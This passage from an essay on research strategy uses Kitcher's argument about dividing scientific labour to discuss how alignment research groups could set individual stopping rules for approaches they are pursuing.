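| 6 | 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |

A group that cares only about its own success should choose A, where its chance is 21%, compared with 9% on B. But if all ten groups choose A, the last few add almost nothing, because the first six would probably have solved the problem if A could solve it. The community does best when four groups work on B, even though B is probably wrong. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can help produce this division, because a scientist who expects to be the tenth person on A may prefer to be one of the few on B.

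This is a good argument against giving every group the same stopping rule. If they all read the same negative results and stop at 10%, they will abandon the method at about the same time. Groups can still set their own rules, because the community needs only some of them to keep working on the method and benefits if the rest move on promptly.

The example also assumes that a small team has a fair chance of success. Some approaches may need 20 people or an expensive model before they produce anything, so two people on approach B might achieve nothing. The alignment field is small enough for this to matter. Resolution now has a team of five working on agent foundations, and it is hard to say whether that is a sensible minority or too few to make progress.

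A group's own stopping rule can account for this. When the group reaches its limit, it could count the other teams working on the method, then move everyone to other work if there are at least two, or keep one or two people on the method if there are none.
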